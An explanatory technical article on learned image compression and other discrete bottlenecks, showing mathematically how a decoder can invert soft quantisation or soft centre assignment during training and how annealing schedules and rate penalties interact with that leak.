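# How a decoder can undo soft quantisation, leaving a discrete bottleneck unenforced during training

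## Discrete bottlenecks and why they are hard to train

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which training tunes until the outputs suit the task. Some networks contain a discrete bottleneck, a point designed to let through only one of a finite set of codes. The network's encoder produces the code, and its decoder uses the code to do the task.

Image compression is the clearest case. *Lossy Image Compression with Compressive Autoencoders* (Theis, Shi and colleagues, 2017) describes a compressor whose encoder turns a picture's colour values into a smaller set of real numbers, called coefficients. A rounding step replaces each coefficient with the nearest whole number. These whole numbers are the code stored in the file, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from them. The version for small files uses 64 whole numbers for each block of 8×8 pixels, which has 192 colour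 values in the original picture.

The JPEG format of 1992 works on the same plan. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (Yang, Mandt and Theis, 2023) describes it as a fixed linear formula that turns pixels into coefficients, a rounding step, and the same formula in reverse. A learned compressor replaces the formulas with neural networks and keeps the rounding. Quantising one number at a time remains the dominant choice because it is simple and fits the methods that turn codes into files, according to *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (Lu, Shi and Ma, 2026). In 2025, the JPEG standards committee published the first part of JPEG AI, the first international image coding standard based on end-to-end learning. Each position in its code stands for a block of 16×16 pixels (*Overview of Variable Rate Coding in JPEG AI*, 2025).

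### What a discrete code is for

A file holds a finite number of bits, and an arbitrary real number needs infinitely many. *Soft-to-Hard Vector Quantization for End-to-End Learning Compressible Representations* (Agustsson, Mentzer and colleagues, 2017) points out that one therefore has to map coefficients to a discrete set to store them. Using fewer coefficients is no substitute because, as Theis and colleagues note, a single real number can carry as much information as a large object; its digits could in principle list every pixel of a picture. When Theis and colleagues removed the rounding from a trained compressor, the damage was almost imperceptible, even though the decoder had only a third as many numbers as the picture contained. Restoring the rounding produced visible artefacts. This demonstration used a single picture, but it agrees with the theory that the information is lost in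 the rounding rather than in the narrowing of the network.

Some tasks require a discrete code. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) trained agents that had to cooperate through one-bit messages. One test comes from an old riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time, in random order, and can communicate with later visitors only by turning a light switch on or off. They go free if one of them correctly announces that everybody has been in the room. With three prisoners the switch is enough, since from the third day on a visitor only needs to know whether one or two prisoners have been there before. In another test, each agent sees a handwritten digit and has to guess its partner's digit after receiving four one-bit messages, whose 16 combinations are enough to identify ten digits. During training the messages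 were real numbers with added noise, but in use they were bits, so a protocol that depended on sending intermediate values such as 0.37 would not have worked.

A third use is to make a network's reasoning legible. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train networks to predict named concepts, such as a bone spur in an x-ray, and then to predict a label, such as the severity of arthritis, from those concepts. A doctor can mark the bone spur as absent and see whether the network still predicts severe arthritis. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, list healthcare, finance and autonomous driving as fields where people want legible reasoning, but argue that the usual design imposes no true bottleneck.

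Discarding information can even improve the result. In *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models*, Łańcucki, Marxer and colleagues (2020) added a discrete bottleneck to a speech recogniser. The phoneme error rate fell from 11.6% without the bottleneck to 9.8% with it when they used their best training recipe. With the standard recipe it rose to 16.9%, so the benefit depends on how the network is trained.

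### How much a code can carry

Suppose a code consists of m symbols and each symbol takes one of L levels. There are then Lᵐ different codes, and picking out one of them takes

log₂(Lᵐ) = m log₂ L bits.

A symbol with n levels carries at most log₂ n bits, which is one bit for two levels and about 9.97 bits for 1,000 levels. No decoder can get more than this out of the symbol.

The levels can be vectors instead of single numbers. In the networks that Łańcucki and colleagues study, the quantiser has a list of K vectors, called the codebook, and replaces the encoder's output with the nearest one. Such a vector may have hundreds of entries, but it conveys only which of the K vectors was chosen, which takes log₂ K bits to specify.

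Agustsson and colleagues used 1,000 levels for their image compressor, with one symbol for each 2×2 patch of coefficients. In one setting, with 32 channels of coefficients at an eighth of the picture's width and height, there is one symbol for every eight pixels. This limits the rate to about 1.25 bits per pixel, compared with 24 for an uncompressed image. Without the quantiser, the four coefficients behind each symbol, stored as usual at 32 bits each, have room for 128 bits instead of the intended limit of about 10.

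A network may use much less capacity than the limit allows. Łańcucki and colleagues also trained a network on old Dutch handwriting with a codebook of 4,096 vectors, which allows up to 12 bits per symbol. With the standard training recipe, the network's codebook use was equivalent to choosing among about 322 equally common vectors, or 8.3 bits per symbol. Their best recipe raised this to 2,446 vectors, or 11.3 bits.

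### Rate and distortion

Whole numbers have no largest member, so a compressor that rounds to whole numbers has no fixed L. An encoder could multiply all its coefficients by 1,000 before the rounding, keep three more decimal places of each, and spend about ten more bits on every one. What prevents this is a price on bits in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. In the form that Yang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues give, the loss is

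R + λD.

R is the rate, the number of bits the code takes. It equals −log₂ P(code), averaged over the pictures, where P is a probability model trained with the rest of the network. A code with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a code with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The formula closely matches real file sizes because entropy coding, the last step before the file is written, gives common codes short bit strings and rare codes long ones.

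D is the distortion, the error in the decoder's reconstruction, commonly measured as the mean squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixel values. The factor λ sets how many bits a given reduction in error is worth. Both terms are necessary, because giving every picture the same code would minimise the rate at zero bits, and the distortion term alone does not prevent the multiplication by 1,000.

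The rate term, which penalises the use of bits, can drastically reduce file size. In a test of picture quality, the files of Theis and colleagues averaged 0.245 bits per pixel at the lowest of three settings. That is about 16 bits for a block of 8×8 pixels, or a quarter of a bit for each of its 64 integer coefficients. This is possible only if most of the coefficients are easy to predict, and the rate term does push them towards sparsity, with most at or near zero.

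Papers differ in which term they multiply by the factor, so comparing them requires checking this. Theis and colleagues write β for λ and multiply the distortion by it. Agustsson and colleagues multiply the rate by their β. *Cool-chic 5.0* (Ladune, Philippe and colleagues, 2026), which describes a current compressor, does the same with its λ, so a larger λ there means smaller files rather than better pictures.

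### Why rounding stops gradient descent

Gradient descent computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter, which is how fast the loss changes as that parameter changes. It then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

Suppose the encoder produces a coefficient of 2.3, which rounds to 2, and the decoder multiplies the rounded value by 10. If the right answer is 27, the output is 20 and the squared error is 49. A coefficient of 2.6 would round to 3, giving an output of 30 and a squared error of 9. But coefficients of 2.29 and 2.31 still round to 2 and leave the error at exactly 49, so the derivative is zero and the encoder does not change.

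Nothing in this depends on the numbers chosen. The graph of rounding is a staircase. On every step it is flat, with derivative zero, and at the edges, halfway between whole numbers, it jumps and has no derivative. The chain rule of calculus gives the derivative for a parameter w of the encoder as a product:

(change of loss with code) × (change of code with coefficient) × (change of coefficient with w).

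The middle factor is zero almost everywhere, so the product is too, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the encoder's parameters receive no gradient. Other discrete operations have the same problem. *Compression Through Time* (2026) describes it for the sign function, which keeps only whether a number is positive or negative. Removing the encoder network does not help either. Cool-chic adjusts each picture's coefficients directly, about a million for a high-resolution image, and Ladune and colleagues report that the quantiser still cancels the gradient for everything upstream of it.

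The decoder still receives a useful gradient. In the example, the derivative of the error with respect to the decoder's multiplier of 10 is −28, so gradient descent will raise the multiplier. The loss of a network with plain rounding in the middle can therefore fall for a good while, as the decoder adapts to an encoder that has not moved from its random starting point.

The rate has a similar problem because P assigns probabilities only to whole numbers, so it has no slope between them. Designers usually get round this by deriving P from a smooth probability density, which does have a slope there.

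The encoder could also learn by trial and error, without gradients through the code. Foerster and colleagues compared the two approaches. In the riddle with three prisoners, both learned an optimal strategy within 5,000 rounds, though trial and error was slower. In the game with four one-bit messages, agents using trial and error failed to learn, while agents that passed gradients to each other through real-valued messages succeeded. For a simplified version of their digit games, they explain that until the receiver has learned to interpret a message, every message earns the sender the same average reward, zero, so the sender has no reason to prefer one over another. A gradient gives the sender information about how each message affected the receiver's error. It is hard to see how an encoder for pictures, whose code has thousands of symbols, could learn without gradients.

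### Stand-ins for the quantiser

Designers therefore change the quantiser during training, and *Efficient Evaluation of Quantization-Effects in Neural Codecs* (2025) describes the three families of methods. Soft quantisation replaces rounding with a smooth function that pulls values towards the permitted levels, and training hardens this function step by step until it is practically the same as rounding. The straight-through estimator keeps the rounding in the forward pass, which computes the output from the input, and uses a made-up derivative in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Noise methods add a random number, often between −0.5 and 0.5, to each coefficient to imitate rounding error.

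Many systems combine these methods. Cool-chic 5.0 uses soft rounding with noise for most of training, then switches to real rounding for the last few hundred steps. *The Gap Between Principle and Practice of Lossy Image Coding* (2025) describes a popular recipe that estimates the rate from noisy coefficients but gives the decoder rounded ones, with a straight-through gradient.

All of these supply the missing gradient. But rounding also limits the code to m log₂ L bits, and a function can approximate rounding quite well without imposing that limit. Theis and colleagues noted in a single sentence in 2017 that if a smooth approximation replaced rounding entirely, the decoder might learn to invert it, which would remove the bottleneck. Any stand-in should therefore be judged both on its gradient and on whether it limits what reaches the decoder as tightly as the real quantiser would.

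## Why a decoder can undo soft quantisation

Hard quantisation maps different values to the same code. Rounding turns 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 into 0, so a decoder cannot recover which of them the encoder produced. Soft quantisation only moves values closer together, so the three inputs still give three different outputs, and a decoder can recover the original by mapping each output back to its input. A network that does this trains as if it had no quantiser, and the failure appears only when hard codes replace the soft ones.

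### Three early statements

Theis and colleagues made their 2017 remark about inversion to justify keeping real rounding in the forward pass and using a smooth function only to compute derivatives. They did not train a network that also used the smooth function in the forward pass. In their closest experiment, they removed the rounding from a finished compressor. This shows how much detail the unrounded coefficients hold, but the experiment did not use a soft quantiser.

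In the same year, Agustsson and colleagues built a compressor that does use a soft quantiser in the forward pass and hardens it during training. They warn that hardening too slowly "may allow the network to invert the soft assignments", which results in large weights, and that hardening too fast makes the gradients vanish. An appendix plots picture quality during training with soft and with hard codes. Inversion would widen the gap between the two curves, but so would a decoder that had not yet adjusted to slightly different inputs. The appendices include no run with a deliberately slow schedule and no record of the size of the weights, so the warning, perhaps based on experience, has no measurements there to support it.

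Agustsson and Theis (2020) write in *Universally Quantized Neural Compression* that soft rounding without noise creates no bottleneck, because the function is invertible and the decoder can fully recover the coefficients. This is mathematically true of the function, but they do not test whether a trained decoder does recover the coefficients, since they add noise to the code of every model they train. Kim, Bauer and colleagues (2023) repeat the point for a later compressor in *C3* and conclude that soft rounding still needs noise.

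All three statements are arguments, so they establish that a decoder can undo soft quantisation, but not how often or how completely trained decoders do so.

### Inverting soft rounding

Agustsson and Theis define soft rounding with hardness α as

s_α(y) = ⌊y⌋ + ½ · tanh(αr) / tanh(α/2) + ½, where r = y − ⌊y⌋ − ½.

Here ⌊y⌋ is the largest whole number not above y, tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and r is the signed distance of y from the midpoint between two whole numbers. When y is a whole number, r is −½, the fraction equals −1, and the output equals y. Between whole numbers, the output rises slowly, then quickly around the midpoint, then slowly again. As α approaches 0, the function approaches y, and as α grows, it approaches rounding.

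The table shows the output for three inputs that all round to 0. Agustsson and Theis raised α from 1 to 16 in their training runs.

| Input y | Rounded | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.089 | 0.011 | 0.0000026 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.041 | 0.0000676 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.392 | 0.266 | 0.0392 |
| Steepest slope of the inverse | none exists | 1.2 | 14.8 | 278,000 |

Because tanh always rises and the pieces join at the whole numbers, s_α rises everywhere, and two different inputs never share an output. Solving the formula for y gives the inverse, where v is the soft value that the decoder receives:

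y = ⌊v⌋ + ½ + (1/α) · artanh[(2(v − ⌊v⌋) − 1) · tanh(α/2)].

For α = 5 and v = 0.01145, this returns 0.1. At every finite α, the soft value carries the same amount of information about the picture as the unquantised coefficient.

Raising α makes the inverse harder to compute. The slope of s_α is smallest at the whole numbers, where it equals α / sinh α. To invert it there, the decoder has to magnify differences by the reciprocal, sinh α / α, which grows almost as fast as eᵅ. At α = 16 the outputs for 0.1 and 0.2 differ only in the fifth decimal place. To restore the original gap, the decoder needs an average slope of about 1,500 between those outputs. Its slope has to be about 11,000 at the output for 0.1 and 278,000 at the output for 0. Networks produce steep functions by multiplying by large weights, which probably explains the large weights that Agustsson and colleagues warn about.

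The same flat stretches also shrink the encoder's gradient. By the chain rule, backpropagation multiplies this gradient by the slope of s_α, so wherever the decoder must magnify by a factor of 278,000, the gradient shrinks by the same factor. Agustsson and Theis observe that for large α the slope is close to zero for most inputs and very large for a few. At α = 16, the slope is below 0.01 for about half of all inputs but reaches 8 at the midpoint between two whole numbers. The slope therefore accounts for both inversion under slow hardening and vanishing gradients under fast hardening, so relying on hardness alone to prevent inversion weakens the encoder's training signal.

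### Inverting soft assignment to centres

When the permitted levels are learned vectors instead of whole numbers, designers usually soften the choice of the nearest one. Agustsson and colleagues give each centre c_j a weight that falls with its distance from the encoder's output z, and pass on the weighted average:

φ_j(z) = exp(−κ|z − c_j|²) / Σ_k exp(−κ|z − c_k|²)

Q(z) = Σ_j c_j φ_j(z).

The weights φ_j are positive and add up to 1. As the hardness κ (their σ) grows, the nearest centre's weight approaches 1 and Q approaches hard quantisation. *Exploiting Latent Properties to Optimize Neural Codecs* (2025) describes such weights as the general way to train compressors with learned centres, where they are used both to reconstruct the coefficients and to estimate the rate.

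Agustsson and colleagues do not prove that a decoder can invert Q, but a proof takes only a few lines. Suppose z and the centres are single numbers. Differentiating the weights gives

dφ_j/dz = 2κ φ_j (c_j − Q),

and therefore

dQ/dz = Σ_j c_j · 2κ φ_j (c_j − Q) = 2κ (Σ_j φ_j c_j² − Q²).

The last bracket is the variance of the centres when centre j has probability φ_j. At any finite κ all the probabilities are positive, so the variance is positive if at least two centres differ. Q is therefore strictly increasing, like soft rounding, and so has an inverse.

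Statisticians know this result from another problem. Somebody sends a number X, the receiver measures X plus Gaussian noise, and the receiver's best guess, in the sense of the smallest mean squared error, is the average of the possible values of X weighted by their probability given the measurement. Dytso, Poor and Shamai (2021), in *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise*, show that the slope of this guess equals the remaining variance of X divided by the variance of the noise, and that the guess has an inverse whenever X is not constant. If X is one of the centres, all equally likely, the best guess is exactly Q, with κ equal to one divided by twice the noise variance. For two centres at −1 and 1 the formulas are short. The soft quantiser is

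Q(z) = tanh(2κz),

and its inverse, for a received value q, is

z = (1/4κ) · ln((1 + q)/(1 − q)).

With κ = 1, inputs of 0.3 and 0.8 become 0.537 and 0.922. With κ = 5, they become 0.995 and 0.9999998, which still differ.

In several dimensions, the same differentiation gives a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, equal to 2κ times the covariance matrix of the centres under the weights φ. This matrix is positive definite unless all the centres lie in one hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). When it is positive definite, moving the input from b to a different point a always moves the output at least partly in the same direction, so Q(a) and Q(b) must differ. *Provable Convergence of Plug-and-Play Priors with MMSE denoisers* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) relies on the same property for image denoisers, assuming that the possible signals do not all lie in a lower-dimensional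 space.

The decoder can recover all of z only if the centres do not all lie in one hyperplane, which is a stricter condition than spanning the space in the usual sense of linear algebra. The centres (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the plane, for example, but every soft output lies on the segment between them, so the decoder can recover only the position of z along the line through them. In general, K centres let through at most K − 1 real numbers. Three centres in a space of 100 dimensions should convey at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, but their soft version passes two real numbers of unlimited precision. The compressor of Agustsson and colleagues has 1,000 centres in four dimensions, where five are enough if they do not share a hyperplane, so its soft code preserves all four coefficients.

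Some designers use this extra capacity on purpose. *SoftVQ-VAE* (2024) keeps the weighted average of codebook vectors as the final code of an image model. It presents the result as a continuous code with more capacity than a discrete one, and reports that far fewer code vectors then give the same quality. *The Diffusion Duality, Chapter II* (2026) uses a soft code temporarily in language models that learn to restore corrupted text. For the first half of training, a soft choice replaces the hard choice of each word piece in the input, so the model receives a blend of the corrupted and correct word pieces instead of the corrupted one alone. This makes the task easier and speeds up early training. The extra capacity becomes a problem when a designer treats a soft code as if it were discrete.

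### An example with one number

Suppose a network has to transmit a number x drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 1.5, and the distortion is the mean squared error. The encoder multiplies x by 0.1, so its output y lies between −0.05 and 0.15. Every such y rounds to 0, so the hard code is the same for all inputs and carries 0 bits.

In training, the decoder receives s_α(y) instead. With α = 5, the soft values range from −0.0044 to 0.0229. The input x = 0.5 becomes 0.0044, x = 1 becomes 0.0114, and x = 1.4 becomes 0.0202. A decoder that applies the inverse of s_α and multiplies by 10 returns x exactly, so the training error is 0.

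With hard codes the decoder receives 0 every time and answers 0 every time. Its error is the average of x² over the interval:

½ · (1.5³ + 0.5³)/3 = 0.583.

This is worse than ignoring the code, since a decoder that always outputs 0.5, the middle of the interval, has an error of 1/3. A true one-bit code does much better than either. If the encoder sends y = x, the code rounds to 0 for the lower half of the interval and 1 for the upper half. The decoder outputs that value, and the error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

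The encoder y = x can also work with an inverting decoder. The training error is again 0, and given hard codes, the inverse of s_α maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, which happen to be the correct outputs for a one-bit code. Inversion causes no lasting problem here because the encoder still spreads its values over two levels.

| Encoder and decoder | Bits by hard code | Error in training | Error with hard codes |
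|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0.1x, decoder inverts | 0 | 0 | 0.583 |
| y = x, decoder inverts | 1 | 0 | 0.083 |
| y = x, decoder reads only the rounded code | 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| y = 0.1x, decoder always answers 0.5 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The training error is the same in the first two rows, so minimising it does not favour the encoder that still works after the change to hard codes over the other.

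### Why the rate term misses the leak

Penalising the bit rate does not solve this, because the rate R in the loss R + λD counts the bits of the hard code, while the decoder receives the soft code during training. With y = 0.1x, every index is 0, so the probability model learns to give 0 a probability of 1, and the rate is −log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Rate and distortion are then both zero, which is the lowest loss possible, while the honest code has a loss of 1 + λ/12. When hard codes replace the soft ones, the first network's loss jumps from 0 to 0.583λ.

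The rate term makes the problem worse. Of the two inverting networks in the table, the one with y = x has a rate of one bit and the one with y = 0.1x has a rate of zero. Shrinking the coefficients removes that bit without raising the training error, so a network whose decoder has learned to invert can lower its loss by moving to the encoder that fails with hard codes.

Smooth versions of the rate have the same problem. *Exploiting Latent Properties to Optimize Neural Codecs* gives the usual version, in which the probability of a coefficient is the area under a learned density curve within half a unit of it. All the soft values in the example lie within 0.03 of each other, so a density concentrated on them lies entirely within half a unit of each one. Each coefficient therefore has probability 1, and the rate is again 0 bits.

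Agustsson and colleagues instead compare two histograms, one of the hard indices and one that adds up the soft weights. With centres at 0 and 1, κ = 5 and y = 0.1x, all hard indices point to centre 0, and centre 1 receives 1.3% of the soft weight on average. Their first formula gives a penalty of 0.019 bits. The variant they use for training on small batches swaps the roles of the histograms, which penalises soft weight on rarely used centres more. Its penalty is 0.13 bits if the histogram of hard indices gives centre 1 a share of one in a thousand, and higher if the share is smaller. This is still far below the one bit needed by a code that carries its information in the hard indices, and the decoder can recover x exactly from the soft code.

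An accurate penalty on the code's rate would have to depend on which values the decoder can distinguish. Without noise, the decoder can distinguish any two different soft values, so the code's true rate is unlimited.

### Why gradient descent moves towards inversion

The decoder can learn the inverse gradually, because recovering more detail always lowers the loss and gradient descent never has to pass through a worse network. Take a much weaker decoder that can only multiply the soft value by a number a and add an offset b, and keep the encoder at y = 0.1x with α = 5. At a = 0, the best offset is 0.5 and the error is 1/3. As a increases and b adjusts with it, the output follows x more closely and the error falls. It matches the honest code's 1/12 at a = 41 and keeps falling until a reaches about 77, where it is 0.015. With hard codes, this final decoder outputs 0.03 for every input, and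 its error is 0.55.

On any task, a decoder that can invert the soft quantiser can also round the result and then do whatever a decoder for hard codes would do. The best network with a soft bottleneck therefore does at least as well in training as the best network with a hard one, and usually better because it has more information. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) makes the corresponding argument for networks whose units should end up as logic gates such as AND and OR. In training, each unit is a weighted mixture of gates. These mixtures include every discrete network, so the lowest loss among them is equal to or lower than the lowest loss among discrete networks. This argument compares only the best networks of each kind, and training may find neither, so switching a particular trained network to discrete gates can raise or lower its loss.

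A toy experiment suggests how much a network gains by undoing its quantiser. *Efficient Evaluation of Quantization-Effects in Neural Codecs* trains a small encoder and decoder to pass on 30 numbers with four possible values each, 60 bits in total. Without a quantiser, the error approached zero very quickly. With a hard 60-bit code, in principle enough for a perfect result, and a straight-through gradient, the error settled at about 0.13. Doubling the code to 120 bits brought the error close to the level without a quantiser. A network that perfectly inverts its soft quantiser is equivalent to one without a quantiser, so in this setting it would avoid the error of 0.13. The paper mentions soft quantisers as something its method could test, but its experiments cover only straight-through gradients and noise.

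*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) also gives direct evidence that trained networks use signals too faint for people to notice. In the paper, one network turns aerial photographs into street maps and another turns the maps back into photographs. Training rewards the pair when the restored photograph matches the original. Many different photographs, with other roof colours or trees in other places, fit the same map, so the map should not contain enough information for a close match. Yet the restored photographs were nearly identical to the originals, down to details in regions where the map looked empty. The paper traces this to a faint, fine-grained pattern that the first network adds to the map and the second one reads. No quantiser is involved, and the hidden code arises from the encoder as much as from the decoder. But the incentive is the same as with soft quantisation, and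 the networks learned the code through gradient descent without anyone designing it.

### What limits inversion

The first obstacle is training time. In the example with the two-parameter decoder, the soft values vary so little that the gradient for a is weak. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 needs about 92,000 steps to move the parameter a roughly two thirds of the way to its best value. At α = 16, it needs about half a trillion. This obstacle is smaller in real networks. Common optimisers such as Adam enlarge the steps when gradients are small, and many networks have normalisation layers that rescale their input to a standard spread, which provides much of the magnification without any training.

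Weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, discourages steep functions, but how much depends on its strength. Agustsson and colleagues use a factor of 10⁻¹², so a single weight of 10,000 adds only 0.0001 to the loss. Depth also weakens the penalty, because four layers that each multiply by 10 magnify as much as one weight of 10,000, but the squares of their weights sum to 400 instead of 100 million.

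The decoder's capacity matters because the full inverse has a steep stretch at every whole number. Kim and colleagues describe coefficients above 50 in an early version of Cool-chic, the compressor that fits a small network to each picture. Its decoder has at most four layers, each no more than 40 units wide, so it would struggle to reproduce dozens of steep stretches accurately. If the encoder keeps its values near one level, as in the example, the decoder needs to reproduce only one. Larger decoders can reproduce more. Agustsson and Theis found that soft rounding helped a deep compressor less than a simple linear one, and suggested that deep networks can imitate part of what soft rounding does. Their models included noise, so this is indirect evidence about capacity, not an example of inversion.

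Only numerical precision strictly limits a decoder's ability to undo soft quantisation. Computers store numbers with finitely many digits, so soft values that are close enough together become equal. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, which at α = 16 leaves around 40 distinguishable soft values for inputs between 0.9 and 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many networks use to save memory, the gap just below 1 is about 0.004. If a network stores its soft values in this format at α = 16, all inputs between roughly 0.7 and 1.3 come out as exactly 1, so the soft quantiser becomes a hard one in that range. Floating-point numbers are much closer together near 0, so small differences such as those in the example can survive there.

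All these obstacles assume that the encoder places its values where the soft quantiser is flat. It can also place them where the quantiser is steep. Let the encoder in the example send

y = 0.475 + 0.05x,

so that y runs from 0.45 to 0.55, around the midpoint between two levels. Even at α = 16 the soft values then spread from 0.17 to 0.83. A decoder that multiplies by 2.8 and adds an offset has a training error of 0.0009, about a hundredth of the honest code's error, and it needs no large weights, no unusual precision and little training. The rate term charges one bit, since half the inputs round to 0 and half to 1, but the decoder receives far more than one bit. With hard codes its answers are −0.9 and 1.9, both outside the range of x, and the error is 0.89.

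It is unknown whether trained networks settle into this arrangement. The encoder would have to keep moving its values closer to the midpoint as α rises, though the gradients there are strong. Agustsson and colleagues mention large gradients for values equally close to two centres as a reason for switching to hard assignments near the end of one of their training runs. Large weights are therefore one possible sign of inversion, but their absence does not rule it out. Harder assignments make some inverses difficult to learn, but only fully hard codes, or noise large enough to hide the differences between soft values, limit the information that can pass through the bottleneck for every encoder and decoder.

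## Hardening the soft quantiser during training

One remedy is annealing, which makes the soft quantiser fully hard before training ends. Annealing starts with a low hardness κ, which lets gradients through to the encoder, and raises κ step by step. Many papers describe this as lowering a temperature, the inverse of the hardness.

### Too slow and too fast

If κ rises slowly, the decoder has time to learn the inverse and can adjust it after each rise instead of relearning it. With centres at −1 and 1, the inverses for κ = 5 and κ = 5.1 differ by only 2%, so a decoder that has learned the first can easily learn the second.

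If κ rises quickly, the encoder loses its gradient before it has learned much. With the same two centres, the slope of the soft quantiser at z = 0.5 is 0.84 for κ = 1, 0.0018 for κ = 5 and 0.00000016 for κ = 10. If z belongs with the other centre, the encoder can hardly correct the mistake once κ is this high. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *HESTIA*, a paper on compressing language models, that in the limit the slope vanishes everywhere except at the boundaries between levels.

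The same trade-off appears when designers harden the quantiser with a penalty instead of a steeper function. *Revisiting Adaptive Rounding with Vectorized Reparameterization for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes a method for choosing whether to round each weight of a language model up or down. Each choice is represented by a number h between 0 and 1, and the penalty 1 − |2h − 1|^β pushes h towards one end. At h = 0.9 the penalty is 0.99 for β = 20 and 0.36 for β = 2. A large β makes the penalty almost flat over the middle of the range, which can slow convergence, while a small β can force h towards 0 or 1 too early. Training therefore lowers β gradually.

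### An image compressor that sets its own pace

Agustsson and colleagues trained their image compressor on 90,000 pictures, in two stages. The first stage has no quantiser, so for 250,000 steps the encoder's output goes straight to the decoder, while training gradually brings in more channels of coefficients. This stage gives both networks good starting weights, but the decoder also enters the second stage already trained to read continuous coefficients, which are what a decoder recovers when it undoes soft quantisation.

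Next, the method draws the 1,000 centres for the 2×2 patches of coefficients from the encoder's outputs. It then adjusts them by gradient descent to reduce the sum of |z − Q(z)|², the squared distance between each patch and its softly quantised version. That sum is smallest when Q returns its input unchanged, so this step also favours starting with almost no quantisation.

In the second stage, the network learns its weights and centres together under the full loss, including the price on bits, while κ rises. A controller sets κ from two measurements, the error e_H of the network with hard codes and the error e_S of the same network with soft codes:

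gap(t) = e_H − e_S.

The controller compares this gap at step t with a target that shrinks over time, and changes κ in proportion to the difference:

κ(t+1) = κ(t) + K_G · [gap(t) − gap(0) · T/(T + t)].

Agustsson and colleagues set T = 50,000 and K_G = 100. The target is therefore half the initial gap after 50,000 steps, a quarter after 150,000 and a thirteenth after 600,000, when the stage ends.

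The following two steps use invented round numbers. Suppose the initial gap was 0.010 and κ has reached 10 after 50,000 steps.

| Step t | Measured gap | Target | Excess | Change in κ | New κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.002 | +0.2 | 10.2 |
| 50,001 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.001 | +0.1 | 10.3 |

If the gap then fell to 0.004, below the target, the rule would lower κ by 0.1. At the first step the gap equals its target by definition, so κ does not change.

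The paper plots the gap and κ during training for only one choice of T and K_G, so the plots do not show how much the result depends on the pace of hardening.

A reviewer of the paper by Agustsson and colleagues objected that it was unclear how to prevent the network from inverting the soft assignments. The controller partly addresses this, because inversion widens the gap, and a wider gap makes the controller harden the quantiser faster. In the earlier example with one number, the inverting network with y = 0.1x has a gap of 0.583, while a decoder that uses only the rounded code has a gap of 0.

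A small gap does not mean that the code is useful, because a decoder that ignores its code also has a gap of 0. The controller also still needs the designer to choose T, which sets how long a given gap may persist, so hardening can still be too slow or too fast. Because the target is a fraction of the initial gap, the rule allows a large gap early on if the first stage has left one.

### How well the compressor worked

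The finished compressor assigns each patch to its nearest centre, so its test results were obtained with hard codes. Agustsson and colleagues tested five models, at rates between 0.1 and 0.8 bits per pixel, on four sets of pictures. By mean squared error, the models were about as good as JPEG 2000, a successor to JPEG, at rates below 0.3 bits per pixel, and better than JPEG at all reported rates. By structural similarity, which agrees better with human judgement, they were almost always at least as good as JPEG 2000. They did best on pictures from ImageNet, which also supplied their training data, and worst against JPEG 2000 on the 24 pictures of the Kodak set.

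Another test replaced the 1,000 vectors with six levels per coefficient, which allows a similar number of combinations per patch (6⁴ = 1,296). This version needed more bits for the same error, as did a version that kept the vectors but had no penalty on bits.

Annealing can therefore produce a discrete code that works, but it is less clear whether annealing works better than other remedies. Theis and colleagues used a similar architecture but kept real rounding in the forward pass. Agustsson and colleagues considered a direct comparison with that network difficult because the training procedures differed and neither the source code nor the raw results were available.

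### The same method for a network's weights

Agustsson and colleagues also used annealing to compress a trained 32-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The quantiser acts on the network's 464,154 weights, each of which must end up at one of 75 levels. There is no decoder to learn an inverse in the usual sense, but the network can come to depend on weight values between the levels, which it loses when the quantisation becomes hard.

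The schedule for weights was simpler than the one for pictures. κ started at 0.4 and grew by a factor of 1.001 at every step, doubling about every 693 steps. After four passes through the training data, when κ had reached about 8, hard assignment replaced soft assignment and training continued at a tenth of the learning rate. Meanwhile, the penalty on bits moved most weights to a few levels, and the number of bits needed per weight fell from 4.07 early in training to 1.58 at the end.

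The compressed network classified 92.1% of test pictures correctly, compared with 92.6% for the original, at about 20-fold compression. Older methods, which prune, cluster and retrain in separate steps, did slightly better, with the best reaching 92.7% at 22-fold compression. Annealing's advantage here was its simpler procedure.

The effect of a hardness of κ = 8 depends on the distance between centres. When a value lies exactly on one centre, a second centre at distance d receives exp(−κd²) times as much weight. This ratio is 0.0003 at a distance of 1, where quantisation is practically hard, and 0.92 at a distance of 0.1, where it is very soft.

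A network that learns both the code and the centres can offset a rise in κ by shrinking both. If κ grows a hundredfold while the encoder's outputs and the centres shrink tenfold, the soft weights stay the same, and the decoder can recover the same information by multiplying its input by ten. A fixed schedule for κ does not prevent this, whereas the gap-driven controller keeps raising κ as long as the gap exceeds its target. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (Felix Arredondo, Ucan Puc and Astengo Nouguez, 2026) reports some shrinking in practice. When networks were trained with a soft clustering term in the loss, their learned representations contracted, which made a fixed temperature softer relative to the data.

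### How soft to start and how long to stay soft

Recent work on annealing is mostly about the weights of language models. It is more informative about schedules than about inversion, because compressed weights have no separate decoder that could undo the soft quantisation.

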